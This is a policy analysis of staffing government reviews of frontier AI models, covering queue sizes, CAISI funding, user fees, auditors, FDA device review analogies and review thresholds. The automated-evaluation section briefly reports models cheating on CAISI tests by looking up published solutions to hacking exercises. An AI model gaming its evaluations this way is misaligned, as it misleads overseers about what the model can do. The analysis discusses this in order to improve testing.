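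The 531-day average wait is a long-run figure, and an office with four teams would take far more than a decade to reach it. By a rough calculation, if the office opened with no backlog, models would wait about a month and a half at the end of the first year and five months at the end of the tenth. Four teams can finish at most 48.7 reviews a year, so with 49 submissions a year the backlog would keep growing and the average wait would never stabilize.

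Average waits also don't show how many models would face long delays. With five teams, about 19% of models would wait more than 30 days, so a 30-day access window would close before their reviews began. With six teams, about 3% would wait that long.

### Clustered releases and specialist teams

These results assume that submissions arrive at random and independently of each other, that review lengths vary widely around the average, that any team can review any model, and that the office reviews models in the order they arrive.

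It is optimistic to assume that AI models arrive independently, because developers watch their rivals and sometimes release within days of each other, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in September 2026. If the same 48 models arrived in pairs, the average wait with five teams would be 27 days instead of 15. If they arrived in groups of four, the wait would be 51 days, and a sixth team would cut that to 19. An office can reduce clustering by letting developers book review slots in advance, though a developer that expects to lose customers to a rival may not want to wait for its slot.

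The assumption about review lengths is probably pessimistic. If every review took exactly 30 days, waits would be roughly half as long. A fixed testing period therefore shortens the queue, but reviewers may miss more problems.

Specialisation can lengthen waits more than clustering does. If each of the five teams could handle only its own kind of model, and each kind made up a fifth of submissions, the average wait would be 112 days, because one team would often be idle while another had a backlog. An office can avoid some of this delay by training reviewers in more than one field, but it can't easily do so where the law requires a security clearance.

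Six teams would be a sensible minimum for 48 submissions a year. They would be idle about a third of the time on average, which may look wasteful to a budget committee. They could use that time to update their tests, as long as they can drop this work when a new model arrives.

### What CAISI can afford

CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. Congress provided up to $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal scale. At that rate, an eight-person review team would cost $2.8 million a year. Five teams would cost $14 million, leaving almost nothing for CAISI's other work, such as assessing Chinese models and developing standards.

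IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of the tasks the administration has assigned it, and $84 million for all of them. IFP wants a larger CAISI, but it published its assumptions, and its lower estimate is close to the administration's request of $28 million for fiscal year 2027, up from $11 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would add 34 posts to the 93 NIST has for all its work on AI, of which CAISI is only a part.

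In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that sum insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported the increase, according to FedScoop. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. If the bill passes, Congress must still appropriate the money each year.

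CAISI has also had trouble keeping staff. One director was hired in April 2026 and lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A small office can't easily absorb such losses. In the example above, losing one of five teams would turn a 15-day average wait into a backlog with almost no chance of clearing.

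Pay and clearances limit how quickly CAISI could replace them. IFP says senior researchers need salaries above the standard federal cap, which the government can pay only through special hiring authorities. A top-secret clearance can take most of a year, and foreign citizens generally can't get one. A new employee may therefore be able to test a model's general abilities long before they are allowed to see the classified hacking benchmark.

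### Britain and the European Union

Britain spends far more on the same task. ABC News reported that CAISI's $10 million a year was about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer included the loan in CAISI's funding, and both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI has told job applicants that it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of national computing facilities, while IFP's $84 million plan for CAISI sets aside only about $6 million for computing.

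UK AISI's extra money appears to produce results. Transformer found that the documents published with GPT-5.6 and with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. This is weak evidence, because CAISI may report its findings privately, especially those from classified tests. Transformer also reported that CAISI's tests of Fable 5 seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict it. If officials decide without waiting for test results, hiring more testers will not improve the decision.

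The EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but only some of them supervise general-purpose models, because the office also handles research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act. The Commission has tried to make up for this with contractors, and in 2025 it sought bids worth about €9 million over three years for help with evaluating risks. Developers can release models without waiting for the office, so a staff shortage would result in reports that nobody had read closely rather than delayed releases.

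### User fees

If developers paid a fee for each submission, the review budget would grow with the workload. With 48 submissions, a fee of $350,000 per model would cover six teams, and a fee of $1.75 million would cover IFP's full $84 million. Large developers could easily afford either. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July, puts its strictest duties on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. For a company at that threshold, five submissions a year at the higher fee would cost about a quarter of one per cent of its average annual AI spending. The bill includes a fee, but only to cover the cost of keeping a register of developers.

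The main worry about fees is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry that funds it. The risk is greater in AI than in medicine because so few companies would pay the fees. If nine developers funded the office equally and one moved its releases abroad, the office would lose 11% of its income. Fees can also come with promises about review speed, as they do for medical devices, which gives the payers a say in how fast reviewers must work.

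The debate became more urgent in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private, broker-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discussed the problems with this model on the *Lawfare Daily* podcast. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that a body designed only by the US government and the leading companies would lack legitimacy at home and among allies, whose concerns it would not reflect.

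A government can reduce these dangers by fixing the fee in law, charging it regardless of the outcome, and paying for a core staff out of taxes. The reviewers would then gain nothing by clearing a particular model. They would still depend on the industry for part of their funding, but that seems preferable to a backlog that grows because Congress has not acted.

### Borrowed staff and research centres

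The quickest way to add reviewers is to borrow them from other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a task force that already brings in experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Many such experts have clearances and know fields that few AI specialists do, such as nuclear weapons. Under some arrangements their home agency keeps paying them, so they cost CAISI almost nothing extra.

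Agencies that lend staff can recall them, and will want to when a new model seems dangerous. If Kestrel could break into hospital equipment, every agency with computer systems to protect would need its own security experts that week. IFP considers these loans a piecemeal measure that could not staff even its minimal version of CAISI.

Federally funded research and development centres offer a more stable supply of reviewers. These non-profit or university-run organisations do long-term technical work for government agencies, and they include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written by Mingyan Liu, proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of them as assessors under Executive Order 14409. The NSA's director both helps set the order's threshold and applies it, so no outside expert is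 in a position to catch a mistake. Under the proposal, a centre would assess the models and cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

Liu argues that the centres are independent because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI developers for money. That is a real advantage over private auditors, but the centres do rely on the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, and they may hesitate to contradict it. They are also unlikely to be cheaper per person than CAISI's own staff. Liu concedes that adding an assessor takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The extra step would lengthen the review if the agencies waited for the centre's report, but not necessarily if they worked alongside the centre. If a handover added six days to a 30-day review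 and kept the government's team occupied, it would use as much capacity as 20% more submissions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre for the Commerce Department. The new centre could recruit more flexibly than CAISI, but the government would have to build it first, and the existing centres could start much sooner.

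### Private auditors

The FRONTIER Act would move much of the work and cost to private firms. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The largest developers would also have to hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The verification organisation would report at least every six months, and within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

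Illinois has already passed a simpler version. Its law, SB 315, requires annual audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, notes that Illinois does not license the auditors.

Neither law makes a release wait for an audit, so auditors would not replace a test of the new model, but they could shorten it. An auditor who has watched Halden for six months can tell government reviewers how its safeguards work, so the reviewers can start testing Kestrel sooner.

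Independence is the main weakness, since the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The FRONTIER Act bars an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The licensed organisations have a stronger incentive to be careful, because they can lose their licence if a model they verified proves inadequately protected, unless they had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But the bill also shields them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes some of the pressure. It would be safer to let the Commerce Department assign an organisation to each developer and change it every few years.

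Auditors may also add less capacity than they appear to, because they would recruit from the same small group of experts as CAISI and could pay them more. The bill's sponsors seem to have expected a shortage. The duty to use a licensed organisation starts only once one has spare capacity, and the Government Accountability Office would have to report every year on whether there are enough licensed organisations and how independent they are.

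### Automated evaluation

Software adds capacity by shortening each review. If it cut the average review from 30 days to 24, four teams could handle 48 submissions with an average wait of about 16 days, almost the same wait as if a fifth team were added instead. IFP expects most of the cost to come early, when staff build the tests. The tests could then run for many years before needing major updates. Developing evaluations and standards is the largest item in its plan, at $24.6 million a year.

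"Many years" is probably too optimistic. In the *Lawfare* discussion, Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser, said that models keep outgrowing their tests and that regulation makes this worse. A developer can train its model for the test, and it can also measure the model privately and submit it only when it knows the model will pass. Even a secret test like the June order's benchmark would regularly need new questions.

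The evidence on reliability is mixed. In December 2025 CAISI reported that models had cheated in some of its tests, for example by looking up published solutions to hacking exercises. Counting these as successes would overstate what the models could do. Errors that understate a model's abilities matter more for safety. These can occur when a model fails a task only because the question was faulty or the software around the model was badly set up. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of output to find such errors, so automation saves less labour than the speed of the tests suggests.

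An AI model can do some of this reading too. In a 2023 experiment by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better, leaving out ties, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. But GPT-4 tended to favour longer answers and whichever answer came first. Comparing chatbot answers is also much easier than deciding whether a failed attack on a hospital network nearly succeeded.

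Automated tests are safest for detecting dangers that reviewers already understand and for checking whether an updated model still behaves like the version they examined. An office that relies on these tests to clear models should also have people examine a random sample of the models that passed. If they find dangers in several of these, the software is missing too much, and the office can send more models to its human testers.

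## Medical device review and its backlogs

The FDA's review of medical devices shows how an office with deadlines, user fees and thousands of submissions a year works. A 2002 law extended the user-fee system from drugs to devices, and the FDA renegotiates its targets with the industry every five years. It also publishes detailed figures on how long each kind of review takes.

### Risk classes and routes to market

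American law sorts medical devices into three risk classes. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, and companies can sell most of these products without premarket review. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, such as infusion pumps. Class III covers devices that keep people alive or could seriously harm them, such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves.

Most class II devices that need review go through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. A new infusion pump can qualify if it has the same purpose as an older pump and any new technology in it raises no new kind of safety question. Many makers can show equivalence without a clinical trial.

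Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA). GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes this route as more stringent because the maker needs evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, and similarity to another device is not enough. The evidence usually includes a clinical trial.

A new type of device has no predicate, so the law puts it in class III by default, however harmless it is. Its maker can file a De Novo request for the FDA to place it in class I or II instead. If the FDA agrees, the device can serve as a predicate, and competitors can use the quicker 510(k) route.

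Nearly all devices that need review take the lightest of these routes, the 510(k). The FDA received 4,151 510(k)s, 69 De Novo requests, and 90 original PMAs and major PMA supplements in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to its *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. It could not give thousands of devices a full PMA review with anything like its present staff. But the 510(k) route has let through some high-risk devices.

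### One submission through the clock

Suppose a company called Tolland submits a 510(k) for a new infusion pump on 1 February. The FDA first checks that the file is complete, normally within 15 days. A test report is missing, so the agency refuses to accept the submission. Tolland sends a complete version on 1 March, and the review clock starts that day.

The FDA now has 60 days to tell Tolland about any serious problems. On 29 April, day 59, it asks for more evidence that the battery is reliable, which pauses the review clock. Tolland has up to 180 days to answer and takes 150, because it has to run new tests. The clock resumes when the answer arrives on 26 September, and the FDA clears the pump 30 days later, on 26 October.

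The target for a 510(k) is 90 "FDA days", which count only the time when the submission is under review at the agency. Tolland's review took 89 FDA days, so it was on time. But it took 239 calendar days from the submission the FDA accepted, and 267 from the day Tolland first sent its file. Such a wait is fairly common. A fifth of the 510(k)s that the FDA received in fiscal 2024 and later decided took about 243 calendar days or more, according to the FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026). (MDUFA, the Medical Device User Fee Amendments, is the law behind the fees.)

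Refusals like Tolland's first one have become rarer. The FDA turned away 21% of 510(k)s at the first check in fiscal 2023 but only 5% a year later, after it had made companies use an interactive form that guides them through the required contents. Part of the drop may come from a lighter check, since submissions on the new form get a short technical screening instead of the old check. Even so, a standard form is a simple way to prevent arguments about when the review clock should start, and an office reviewing AI models could have one ready before its first submission.

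### Targets met while companies wait

The table covers submissions that the FDA's device centre received in fiscal 2024, nearly all of which it had decided by June 2026. Averages for later years are less reliable because some of the slowest cases are still open. The last column counts all undecided submissions received since fiscal 2023, including those on hold.

| Route | Target | Met target | Average FDA days | Average days with company | Average total days | Pending, 30 June 2026 |
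|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 95% within 90 FDA days | 98.8% | 75 | 69 | 144 | 1,551 |
| De Novo | 70% within 150 FDA days | 98.6% | 121 | 126 | 248 | 53 |
| PMA, no advisory panel | 90% within 180 FDA days | 96.9% | 171 | 149 | 320 | 65 (including panel cases) |

The FDA beat its target on every route, but companies waited about twice the number of FDA days. The figures do not show who was responsible for the extra time. A company may have sent weak evidence, or a reviewer may have asked for tests that were not needed for the decision.

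Device makers and the FDA have long disagreed about review delays. Industry-sponsored reports accused the agency of causing them by asking for information it had not wanted before, and the FDA replied that it was meeting or exceeding its 510(k) goals. Both could be true, because the goals didn't count the time companies spent answering. FDAnews reported in *FDA Details Time Clock Strategies for PMAs, 510(k)s in Draft Guidance* that the 2012 fee agreement introduced the first goals that counted every calendar day.

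The FDA and the industry share responsibility for the total-time goals, and they have done much worse on these than the FDA has on the targets that count only its own days, none of which it missed in fiscal 2023 or 2024. The average 510(k) from fiscal 2023 took 127 days, just inside the goal of 128, but the average PMA took 302 days against a goal of 290. In fiscal 2024 the 510(k) average rose to 139 days, against a goal of 124. (The FDA calculates these averages by a method set in the fee agreement, so they differ somewhat from those in the table.) The 510(k) average for fiscal 2025 will almost certainly exceed the goal of 112 days, since the cases decided by June 2026 had taken 141 days on average and 98 were still open.

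Even the total days do not include the month Tolland lost when the FDA refused its first file, or the time many companies spend seeking the agency's advice before they apply. The FDA calls a request for this advice a pre-submission and aims to answer it in writing within 70 days. It received 4,502 pre-submissions in fiscal 2025, more than the number of 510(k)s and 26% above the average of the previous five years.

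A PMA decision may not be final. Of the 69 PMAs from fiscal 2023 that did not go to an advisory panel, 14 received a "not approvable" letter, which explains what is wrong with the application. The letter ends the official count of review time, even if the company fixes the problems and wins approval a year later. Average review times for 510(k)s exclude about one in eight of those accepted in fiscal 2024, mostly because the company withdrew its submission or failed to answer in time.

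If a law on AI models stopped counting review time while developers answered the agency's questions, it could create the same gap between official review times and the real wait. The law could require the agency to publish both the official time and the total time from first submission to final decision.

Device decisions also bunch at deadlines, as decisions did in the drug studies. About three-fifths of the PMA decisions in the table came on FDA day 178 or later, with the target at 180. Many companies also respond close to their own deadlines. In fiscal 2024, about two-fifths of De Novo applicants took 177 days or more to answer the agency, which normally allows 180.

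### What the backlog consists of

Most of a backlog of 1,551 510(k)s is ordinary work in progress. The FDA accepted 3,867 510(k)s from fiscal 2025, and those it has decided took an average of 141 days. By Little's law, an office with that intake and review time would have about 1,490 submissions pending at any moment. At the end of that year, 1,580 were actually pending, and many of those were waiting for the company to reply.

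The number of submissions that have used up their 90 FDA days is a better sign of trouble. It passed 200 during the pandemic, when the device centre also had to review many Covid tests and ventilators, and had fallen to 23 by September 2025. At the end of June 2026 these submissions were still only 3% of pending 510(k)s, but their number had almost doubled to 45.

### Staff cuts and the shutdown

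The Trump administration cut more than 3,000 jobs across the FDA in 2025, and by mid-2026 the agency was trying to hire more than 2,000 people, according to MedTech Dive (2026). Former leaders of the device centre said the cuts and later departures had left the remaining staff with large workloads and little support. It is unclear how many people the centre lost. MedTech Dive requested the centre's headcount at the end of fiscal 2025 under the Freedom of Information Act but did not get a number.

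Reviews have become slower since then, though perhaps not because of the cuts. Analysts at the investment bank BTIG found that 510(k)s cleared in the first half of 2026 had taken about 156 days on average, seven or eight more than the year before. For original PMAs, the average rose from about 402 days to 599. The PMA figure is weak evidence because it covers only 23 approvals, a few very slow cases pushed it up, and many of the reviews began before the cuts. The smaller rise for 510(k)s is stronger evidence because it covers 1,669 clearances. The FDA authorised slightly more devices over the same period, so the slowdown did not come from a fall in output.

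Performance also varies between specialist offices, which the overall figures don't show. The office for cardiovascular devices sent its first substantive response to a 510(k) within 60 days in 97% of cases from fiscal 2023, 93% from 2024, 92% from 2025 and 88% so far from 2026. The FDA's overall target is 95%. The decline started before the cuts, so they cannot be the only cause. Over the same years, the office for eye, breathing and dental devices improved from 80% to 95%. An AI office with separate teams for hacking and biology could have a similar imbalance that an average across both teams would not show.

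Overworked staff may also meet their targets by neglecting other work. The FDA missed four of the 18 other commitments due in fiscal 2025, after completing all 16 the year before, one of them late. Some companies complained that its deficiency letters had become less detailed. A vague letter saves a reviewer time but can delay the company by weeks, which don't count as FDA days. A staff shortage would show first in these areas, though none of this proves that reviewers have become less careful.

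The government shutdown of autumn 2025 delayed some applications before they reached the FDA. From 1 October until mid-November, the agency could not accept new applications that required a fee, because Congress had not passed the spending law that lets it collect fees. Its generic drug office received a single new application that October, according to Lachman Consultants' *Thanksgiving Present First Monthly Generic Drug Report of FY 2026 Issued* (2025). The same restriction applied to devices. In the nine months to June 2026, the device centre received 2,781 510(k)s, about 7% fewer than in an average nine months of the year before. The shutdown may explain some of that fall. The FDA's backlog did not include the submissions that companies were waiting to file during those six weeks.

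User fees therefore did not protect device review from a dispute in Congress. If Congress funded AI reviews with fees on the same terms, a shutdown could stop an approval office from accepting any new model for weeks. Congress could avoid this by letting the office collect and spend fees without a new spending law each year.

### The next fee agreement

The FDA's power to collect device fees expires on 30 September 2027. In July 2026 the agency published a draft agreement with the industry for fiscal years 2028 to 2032, known as MDUFA VI, and held a public meeting on 5 August. The agency must send Congress a final version by 15 January 2027, and Congress then has to pass a new law before the current one expires in September.

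The draft mostly keeps the existing targets. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), the goal for a PMA would stay at 285 total days. The goal for a 510(k) would start at 128 total days, the same as in 2023, and fall to 112 by fiscal 2032. That schedule is looser than the present agreement, which already set the goal at 112 for fiscal 2025. The De Novo target would be stricter than in fiscal 2025, with 90% of decisions due within 150 FDA days, up from 70%.

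FDA officials think they have nearly reached the limit on review speed. *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes Barbara Marsden of the device centre as saying of its targets, "This is realistically as high as we can go." The agency plans to make reviewers more consistent instead. It would also answer short follow-up questions to a pre-submission within 45 days, and charge $2,000 for some first requests, which companies could later deduct from the fee for a full submission.

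The draft is weak on staffing. The current agreement set hiring goals, but the draft would only require the FDA to publish the number of staff in each device office twice a year and its hiring once a year. Mark Leahey, who negotiated for device makers, said the industry had expected more reviewers to be in place by now. He hoped the new agreement would let the agency rebuild its staff, and said unspent fees could go back to companies as credits.

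Under the draft, the FDA would collect about $580 million a year, more than two-thirds of it from annual registration fees. A similar fee structure could make a fee-funded AI office less likely to depend on approving models for income. If developers paid most of their fees annually, the office's income would barely change when it refused a model or when a developer released fewer.

### The wait for the first device of its type

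*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by the economist Ariel Dora Stern, found that companies that were first to seek approval for a new type of high-risk medical device spent 34% longer in the approval process than the companies that followed them, a difference of 7.2 months. Stern estimated that a delay this long adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first, perhaps because they could least afford the wait.

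Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device's technology was, but fell substantially when the FDA published objective guidelines on what evidence it wanted for that type of device. Much of the delay for the first device of a type therefore seems to come from uncertainty about the rules rather than unfamiliar technology. The FDA may publish guidelines mainly for devices it already understands well, which would explain part of the fall. Still, the result fits the increase in pre-submissions, which companies use to find out what the agency will ask for.

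Almost every frontier model is the first of its kind in some respect, so its developer could face this delay with each release. Stern's finding strengthens the case for publishing the parts of an AI review that are safe to disclose, such as the format of the evidence and the kinds of risk reviewers will test.

### Europe's certification backlog

In the European Union, organisations called notified bodies certify most medical devices. National governments appoint these bodies, and manufacturers pay them. After a French company was caught filling breast implants with industrial silicone, the EU passed the Medical Device Regulation in 2017. The regulation required more clinical evidence and moved many products, including much medical software and reusable surgical instruments, into stricter review.

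The regulation also reduced the supply of reviewers just as it created more work for them. Every notified body had to reapply for appointment under tougher conditions, and some did not. Devices already on sale needed new certificates, even if they had been in use for years without trouble. The old certificates were due to expire by May 2024.

By late 2022 it was clear that the notified bodies, of which only 36 had been appointed, could not finish in time. They had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates by October, according to the European Commission, and a certificate commonly took 13 to 18 months. Nearly 23,000 old certificates were due to expire, around 17,000 of them in the first five months of 2024. The notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by the deadline. Hospitals could have lost products they relied on because the reviews were unfinished.

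In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign a contract with a notified body by that September. It also could not make significant changes to the device's design or purpose. The last condition stopped companies from using the extension to sell an essentially new product, but it gave them a reason to put off improvements. The number of notified bodies has since grown to about 50, and the Commission has proposed moving some medical software back into lower classes.

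The extension was probably the best choice left by 2023, since the alternative was to remove thousands of useful devices from sale. But it means some devices will stay on the market under the old rules for more than ten years after the EU decided those rules were too weak. The EU could have avoided much of this by phasing in the new requirements one risk class at a time, starting each stage only when enough notified bodies were ready.

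The FRONTIER Act would avoid a similar crisis, because the largest AI developers would have to hire a verification organisation only once one had spare capacity. But the duty may never start if too few organisations apply. A fixed start date for the riskiest models would deal with both problems if the government did the reviews that private firms could not. An approval law would also need a rule for models already in use. If it required a new review of each by the same date, as the EU did with devices, it would create a backlog as soon as it took effect.

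### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models, cites the FDA's drug and device reviews as successes but bases most of its design on aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before training a model above a certain size. During training, the regulator would list the conditions for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and could release the model only if the results met the conditions.

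This plan deals with part of the timing problem, because the two sides would settle disagreements about evidence while the model was still in training. Device makers use pre-submissions for the same purpose. According to the report, a regulator would also have few models to examine. The FDA receives more than 4,000 new device submissions a year, compared with the 48 models in the staffing example above. An AI office is therefore unlikely to have a backlog of routine cases like the one in device review, though a few difficult models could still overwhelm it.

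The comparison with medical devices is weakest on what reviewers would measure. A trial of an artificial heart valve counts deaths, strokes and valve failures among a known group of patients over a set period. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model, which may write a school essay for one user and search hospital software for flaws for another. *Certified Safe* lists choosing requirements and designing experiments that can reliably test them among the main obstacles to its plan. A faulty valve also harms the patient who has it, whereas a model like Kestrel could harm hospitals that never used it, so a trial among its users would miss the worst danger.

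AI models also change much faster than devices. A company may sell the same pacemaker for years, and the FDA can review each change separately. In fiscal 2025, the agency received 491 requests for smaller changes to approved high-risk devices, some of which companies could have avoided with a pre-authorised change plan. An AI developer may alter a model several times in a month. A PMA-style review, at an average of 320 days, would last longer than four typical gaps between main releases combined, and the average 510(k) review would last longer than two.

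A faster AI review modeled on the 510(k) route might work for a small update, since the developer could compare the new version with its predecessor. It would work badly for a new frontier model, because developers release these models to do things that earlier ones could not, and a new ability is the kind of difference that raises new safety questions.

AI reviews could be much faster than device reviews because developers can rerun many tests on a model within hours, and reviewers can run their own without waiting for the company. Device companies often need months to answer the FDA because they have to run laboratory tests or follow patients. The averages of 144 and 320 days are therefore poor predictions of how long an AI review would take.

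*Certified Safe* supports its choice of aircraft certification by citing the safety record of American commercial aviation, which it puts at two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That impressive record depended on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control as well as design approval. It also excludes two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people aboard. American regulators had certified the aircraft as a new version of an older model.

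## Which models and which changes need a new review

A law on AI review would have to define which models need a review and, like the rules for aircraft, when a changed product counts as new. It would also have to specify whether the review comes before public release or before the developer's own staff start using the model.

### Thresholds for models

Most AI laws select models by training compute, the number of calculations that training takes, because a developer can estimate it in advance. A common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but about two-fifths of the 10²⁶ threshold in American state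 laws.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. Its stricter duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two figures. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough to work as a national standard. These laws use the thresholds to decide who must publish safety documents, but a law on government review could use them too.

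A law can also select models by measured capability, as developers do in their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 such policies, which set the capability levels at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards. Executive Order 14409 also uses measured capability, but its threshold is classified.

Each kind of threshold fails on some models. Suppose a start-up with no revenue uses 10²⁴ operations to train a small model on biology papers, and the model can help someone make a virus more dangerous. Thresholds based on compute or revenue would miss it. A capability test would catch it, but only if somebody had a reason to test a small model from an unknown company.

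Small models can be surprisingly capable. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics in 2024 but almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and need another law. The July text of the House's FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to such models.

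Compute thresholds also catch large but harmless models. Llama 3.1 is above the EU's threshold, but anyone has been able to download it since July 2024 and many newer models can do more, so a new model of similar ability would add little risk. As computing gets cheaper, more models like this will cross any fixed threshold. Reviewing them endangers no one, but it wastes time, and in a small office even a modest rise in submissions can make the queue much longer.

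A model can also improve after its initial training. If Halden trains Kestrel with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 1.5 × 10²⁵ of further training, the total passes California's threshold. If Halden instead lets Kestrel run for longer before it answers, the model may improve just as much while its training compute stays the same. A capability threshold would work in both cases if someone retested the model. A revenue threshold would cover Kestrel whatever Halden did to it, as long as Halden's revenue were high enough.

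Compute is also becoming harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing power used to produce artificial training data, or used in a failed run that the developer had to restart. If states answer differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. Capability thresholds have a more serious problem, because a developer that has to submit any model with a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for such abilities. Revenue thresholds miss companies like Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product.

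These thresholds would work better in combination. Models above a compute or spending threshold could take a short government test of capability, and the result could determine which of them get a full review. The start-up's biology model would still avoid review unless the government could also review any model when there is specific evidence of danger, as the European Commission can designate models below its threshold.

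### What counts as a new model

SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. It leaves developers to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if that change makes a new risk assessment necessary. Its examples are publishing the weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model. The definition is partly circular, because a developer would consult it to find out whether a new assessment is necessary. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write clearer criteria.

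Which models and changes need a new review depends heavily on the unit of review. A government could review each version (a distinct set of weights) or each family (all the models built on the same base weights). Or it could review the developer's whole process for testing and releasing models, and leave individual changes to the developer. The table shows what would happen if each rule were applied literally.

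| Change to a reviewed model | Unit: version | Unit: family | Unit: developer's process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | New review | No new review | Developer tests it |
| Connection to a new tool | No new review | No new review | Developer tests it |
| Removal of a safeguard outside the weights | No new review | No new review | Developer tests it |
| Price cut | No new review | No new review | Developer considers it only if its process covers prices |

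Reviewing every version would overwhelm the government, because many developers let customers fine-tune models, and each customer's copy has slightly different weights. Most of these changes affect only tone or specialist vocabulary. But fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing harmful requests, so exempting all fine-tuned versions would be risky.

The tool connection matters more in Kestrel's case, because Kestrel can break into hospital equipment only if it has the right tools. If Halden adds them a month after the review, they create a new danger without changing the weights. Removing a safeguard can have a similar effect. For example, a reviewer who saw only Anthropic's Fable would learn little about what users could do with Mythos, which has the same weights. Testing the weights with safeguards off and the strongest available tools connected would cover many later changes. The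 government could then specify which tools and safeguards its decision depends on, and require a new review if the developer changed them.

A price cut makes a model cheaper to misuse, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Suppose Kestrel breaks into a hospital network once in 100 attempts, and each attempt costs $50. A successful attack then costs $5,000 on average, and an 80% price cut would reduce that to $1,000. Reviewing the model again after every price cut would still be excessive. Instead, reviewers could report both whether an attack is possible and how often it succeeds, so that officials can recalculate the cost when the price changes.

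### Change plans agreed in advance

The FDA avoids reviewing every change to a medical device by authorising some changes in advance. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. Congress gave these plans a clear legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices two years later.

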